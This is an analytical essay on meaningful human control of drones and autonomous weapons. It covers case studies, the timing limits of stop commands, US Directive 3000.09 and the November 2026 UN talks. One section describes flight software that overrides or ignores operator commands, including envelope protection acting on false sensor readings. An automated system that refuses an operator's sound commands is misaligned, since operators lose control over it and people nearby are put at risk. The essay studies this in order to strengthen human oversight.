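| Watchkeeper WK042 | Partly. It stayed over the sea as the crew wanted, but its speed control followed false readings | Weakly. The commander suspected the right fault, but Thales did not know everything its software could do |
| SkyRanger | In open air, yes. Under a bridge deck, no | Yes. The team knew what the drone would do and kept it out from under the deck |
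| Amazon drones | No. Stopping the propellers protects people near a landed drone, and neither drone had landed | Partly. Amazon can answer for the software update but apparently did not foresee its effect |
| Weapon without a link | Only to the operator's reasons at the time of approval, and to later changes the software can detect | Only if someone knew how the tracking could fail and accepted that nobody could call off the attack |

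The SkyRanger was more restrictive for its task than WK042, but its operators had better control. Both aircraft had software that responded badly to a sensor problem. The bridge team could predict the SkyRanger's response, so they changed their plan and lost only part of the inspection. WK042's crew could not have confidently done the same, because Thales's description of how the software rejected bad readings was incomplete.

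Whether the Amazon case meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on when people need to understand the system. After the motors shut down and two drones fell, engineers could explain the shutdowns and change the software, which helps with accountability but came too late to prevent those crashes. By flying the drones at its own test range, however, Amazon had limited the damage an unforeseen fault could cause, which was a form of control by design even though the landing logic failed.

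Tracking weakens the longer the weapon's attack continues after approval, because the operator's reasons have more time to change. A record of who approved the attack does not satisfy tracing if that person had too little training to know how the guidance could fail.

### When a stop button does not help

A stop command works only if the operator has time to use it:

time to notice + time to decide + link delay + time to take effect < time left.

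Suppose an operator approves an attack when the drone is 300 metres from its target. At 25 metres per second, it will arrive in 12 seconds. An ambulance pulls up halfway through, leaving six seconds. In Kenny and Fern's simulator, pilots took an average of 3.5 seconds to accept or reject a manoeuvre after an alert. If the operator takes as long to respond, and the link delay adds half a second and the drone needs one second to turn away, the operator has one second to notice the ambulance without an alert. If the link has failed, the operator cannot call off the attack.

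A better button would therefore prevent few of these mistakes. In an invented example, operators would want to stop 100 attacks if they knew all the facts. If the link survives in 30 of them and the operator notices the problem in time in half of those, the operator can stop 15. Designers should therefore ask how often operators can use a stop command before counting it as control.

A stop button would have had no effect on the Amazon drones because they had already stopped their motors. WK006's crew already had a working abort key, so a clear warning would have given them more control than a second abort key.

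Approval buttons have a similar weakness. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's point that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends exercises little or no judgment. In comments on a draft UN text, Article 36 (2024) supports treating weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation" as autonomous. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the rules by adding an approval button that operators don't have time to use properly.

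### When refusing a command helps

PX4's more automated modes ignore the disarm switch during flight. A pilot who accidentally knocks the switch still wants the drone to stay in the air, so the software tracks the pilot's reasons better by ignoring the command than by following it. The same is true when Watchkeeper's ground computer rejects a mistyped height that would take the aircraft into a hill.

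A rough calculation shows when refusal is worthwhile. If p is the share of such commands that are mistakes, a refusal does more good than harm when

p × harm from obeying a mistake > (1 − p) × harm from refusing a sound command.

A separate override reduces the harm that can result when software ignores an operator's command. PX4 can safely ignore the disarm switch partly because its kill switch still stops the motors in an emergency. Without the kill switch, a pilot whose drone was flying towards a crowd might have no quick way to bring it down.

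The calculation also depends on good data, which WK042's flight envelope protection did not have. Designers who let software reject a command therefore need to consider what happens when its sensors are wrong, and give the operator a way to make the software ignore those sensors.

DJI's former no-fly zones met this standard for pilots who strayed into them by mistake, but not for fire crews with official permission, who could override the zones only by asking the company.

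### Objections and replies

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who say meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores how people operate systems in practice, and gives designers no concrete guidance. Even its supporters sometimes mean different things by it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can use it more easily.

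Once engineers know which reasons a system should respond to, they can test for tracking with tests no vaguer than other safety tests. For example, they can feed landing software false heights in a simulator and see whether it registers a landing, or move a bus beside a simulated target and see whether the weapon breaks off its attack.

The reply is weaker when people disagree about whose reasons count. A drone pilot may want to film a runway, while the airport wants the airspace clear and a news editor thinks the public should see the pictures. The tracking condition can't settle this dispute, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it depends on a prior choice of norms, which they leave to society and its authorities. It is therefore useful for designers to ask whether a system is under meaningful human control, but a law that used the phrase alone would leave courts to make most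 of the difficult choices.

Another objection is that more human intervention can make a system less safe. On some types of military drone, for example, pilots who landed by hand caused a large share of the accidents. A person who only supervises may also lose skill and attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that the driver of a highly automated car may keep final authority over it but no longer be able to use that authority well.

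That is a good argument against constant intervention, but neither tracking nor tracing requires it. Scholars disagree on how close to the time of an attack human control must be. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues that proper planning can be enough, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in time and space, but doubt that present military procedures give commanders enough understanding of such weapons.

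The case for control by design is strong for routine flight, because engineers can test an automatic landing thousands of times. It is much weaker for rare combinations of faults, as with WK042. To handle such faults, an operator who rarely intervenes needs simulator practice, a clear warning and a command that fits the problem.

The last objection is that counting design choices as control spreads responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. Programmers, testers, managers, buyers and trainers all shape an unmanned aircraft, and each can blame the others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". A related "problem of many things" arises when several sensors and programs work together and investigators struggle to trace the result to any one decision.

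They propose recording who decided what and making those people aware of their responsibility at the time. Good records can also protect the operator. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that accountability is clearer when people can prove that they met reasonable control duties at the critical stage. WK042's crew, for example, could show that they kept a failing aircraft over the sea.

The original tracing condition is too weak for unmanned aircraft. It requires only one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility, and that person could be an engineer who is off duty when the aircraft gets into trouble. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability, is more useful because engineers can apply it to each role separately. For a drone, they would identify what the pilot, the maintenance crew and the software team can each see and change,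 then assign duties to match.

### US policy in December 2026

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply constant human input.

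Several of the directive's rules concern software and displays. In the 2012 text, a weapon must complete its attacks in the time the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. Several Watchkeeper crews lacked similar information and commands.

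The 2012 text also bars a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, from choosing new ones when its link fails. The weapon may still attack the target already selected, so the rule would permit the last-stage guidance now common in Ukraine. The weapon would comply even if it hit the approved lorry after a bus had stopped beside it, although the laws of war might make the attack unlawful.

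Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the department has revised the directive since then, but it is planning a new command for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on guidance issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The command would not in itself change the rules on human judgment.

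### The UN weapons talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its expert group has spent years on a draft that uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the December 2025 version, states would agree not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that they cannot use in line with the laws of war (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025).

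The draft's wording on what people must understand changed repeatedly. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement that effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. By August, the draft included a similar requirement. ICRC (2026), a Red Cross working paper on that draft, also describes a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, as well as specific measures for human judgement and control.

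These provisions correspond fairly well to tracking and tracing. A user who can't predict a weapon's effects can't know whether it will follow the user's reasons. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed measures to improve users' "functional understanding", calling it a key part of meaningful human control. Functional understanding is essentially the first half of the tracing condition, applied to the user instead of to anyone in the chain.

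Article 36 (2025) warned that the phrase "an integrated combination" in the definition of a weapon might cover only weapons with all their functions in one physical unit. A drone whose target recognition ran on a ground computer could then fall outside the rules. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records a change in wording from "user" to "operator". This could narrow attention to the person at the controls, although a commander or programmer may have made the more important decision.

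Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states in September to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. Instead, the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States agreed only that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether it should be binding.

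According to Løvold, who writes for a group that favours a treaty, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The change leaves any state free to block binding rules later.

The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, JURIST reports. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The US and Russian position has some merit, because existing law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon. But existing law doesn't specify what a display must show an operator or what a weapon should do when its link fails.

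China has supported restrictions but defined the weapons it would restrict very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper for the talks, it listed five characteristics, including the absence of human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon after launch. If a weapon must have both to be restricted, a stop command would exempt it, even if jamming usually blocks that command.

The table compares the main texts on the parts of a system that an engineer can design.

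| Text | Legal status | Sensors | Interfaces | Software authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012 wording) | US policy, reissued in 2023 | Covered by general testing | Must be understandable and show system status | Must stop or ask if it can't keep to the intended timing; limits on choosing new targets after a lost link |
| UN expert draft, August 2026 | Draft | Covered indirectly by predictability and reliability | Covered indirectly by explainability | Measures for human judgement and control |
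| UN mandate, November 2026 | Agreed plan for further talks | None | None | None |

The chair of the conference called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is "moving faster than diplomacy". Some observers want to pursue a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block it. But it would not bind states that stayed out, which could include the largest arms producers.

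These military texts give engineers few numerical requirements. The US directive does not specify how long a weapon may continue after losing its link or how quickly a display must warn its operator. Europe's civil geo-awareness standard, which covers far less dangerous aircraft, is more exact and normally allows a drone pilot at least three seconds to react to a warning.
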